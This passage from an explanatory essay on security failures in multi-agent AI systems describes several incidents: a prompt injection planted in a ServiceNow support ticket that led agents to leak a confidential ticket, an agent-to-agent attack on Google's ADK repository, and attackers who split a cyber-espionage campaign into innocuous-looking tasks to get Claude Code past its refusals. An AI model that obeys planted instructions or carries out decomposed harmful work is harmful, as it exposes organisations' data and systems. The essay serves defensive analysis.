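The agents in the OpenAI incident made their own connections, but some products connect agents by default. ServiceNow sells software for handling support tickets and other internal company work. When one of its Now Assist agents can't complete a task, the system can find another agent that can. The security company AppOmni showed how an attacker might exploit this (The Hacker News, *ServiceNow AI agents can be tricked*, November 2025).

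In the demonstration, a user with few permissions planted an instruction in a support ticket. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. That agent's job was to read and summarise tickets, but it enlisted a second agent that could edit records. The second agent copied a confidential ticket into the attacker's own ticket, where the attacker could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The agents ran with the administrator's permissions, so the attacker's lack of permissions did not limit what they could do.

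ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation. By default, agents deployed in the same place join one team and can find each other, often without the administrator realising it. AppOmni recommends putting agents in separate teams that each handle one task, and having a person approve powerful actions. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, so it benefits if customers worry about them. However, ServiceNow's confirmation makes the basic finding credible.

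A general agent with both agents' tools could have leaked the ticket on its own. Dividing the tools would have prevented the leak if the first agent had been unable to reach the second, but with the default settings, the division added very little protection.

*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a newer case involving agents that Google itself was using. One agent could be used to attack another in the public code repository for Google's Agent Development Kit, a set of tools for building agents. Pillar Security, the security company that found the weakness, calls it the first practical case of such an attack in a production system. According to OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), an attacker could have obtained credentials and tampered with proposed code changes. Google deleted the vulnerable workflows and fixed the flaws.

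Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Google paid no reward for the most serious scenario because a person would still have had to accept the malicious change. This requirement is a form of separation of duties, and it fails if the attacker can also fool the person. Within days of the first disclosure, Google added a new agent to the repository. The agent had a list of permitted commands, some of which could do far more than Google intended, and it ran on a machine that held long-lived credentials, much like the token that Cursor found at PocketOS.

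### An attacker who divides the work

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes how attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into other organisations' systems. The attackers divided the work into tasks that looked innocuous on their own. Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

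The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and used AI to automate 80% to 90% of the work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). They breached only a small number of their targets, according to Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025).

Kothamasu and colleagues later measured how much dividing a harmful task can weaken refusals, but the campaign itself can't show how much the division mattered. To find out, someone would have had to give Claude the whole plan and see whether it refused.

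Narrower permissions would have done little to stop the attackers, because they controlled the agent's access themselves. Anthropic says it disrupted the campaign and has taken steps to detect and counter this kind of misuse.
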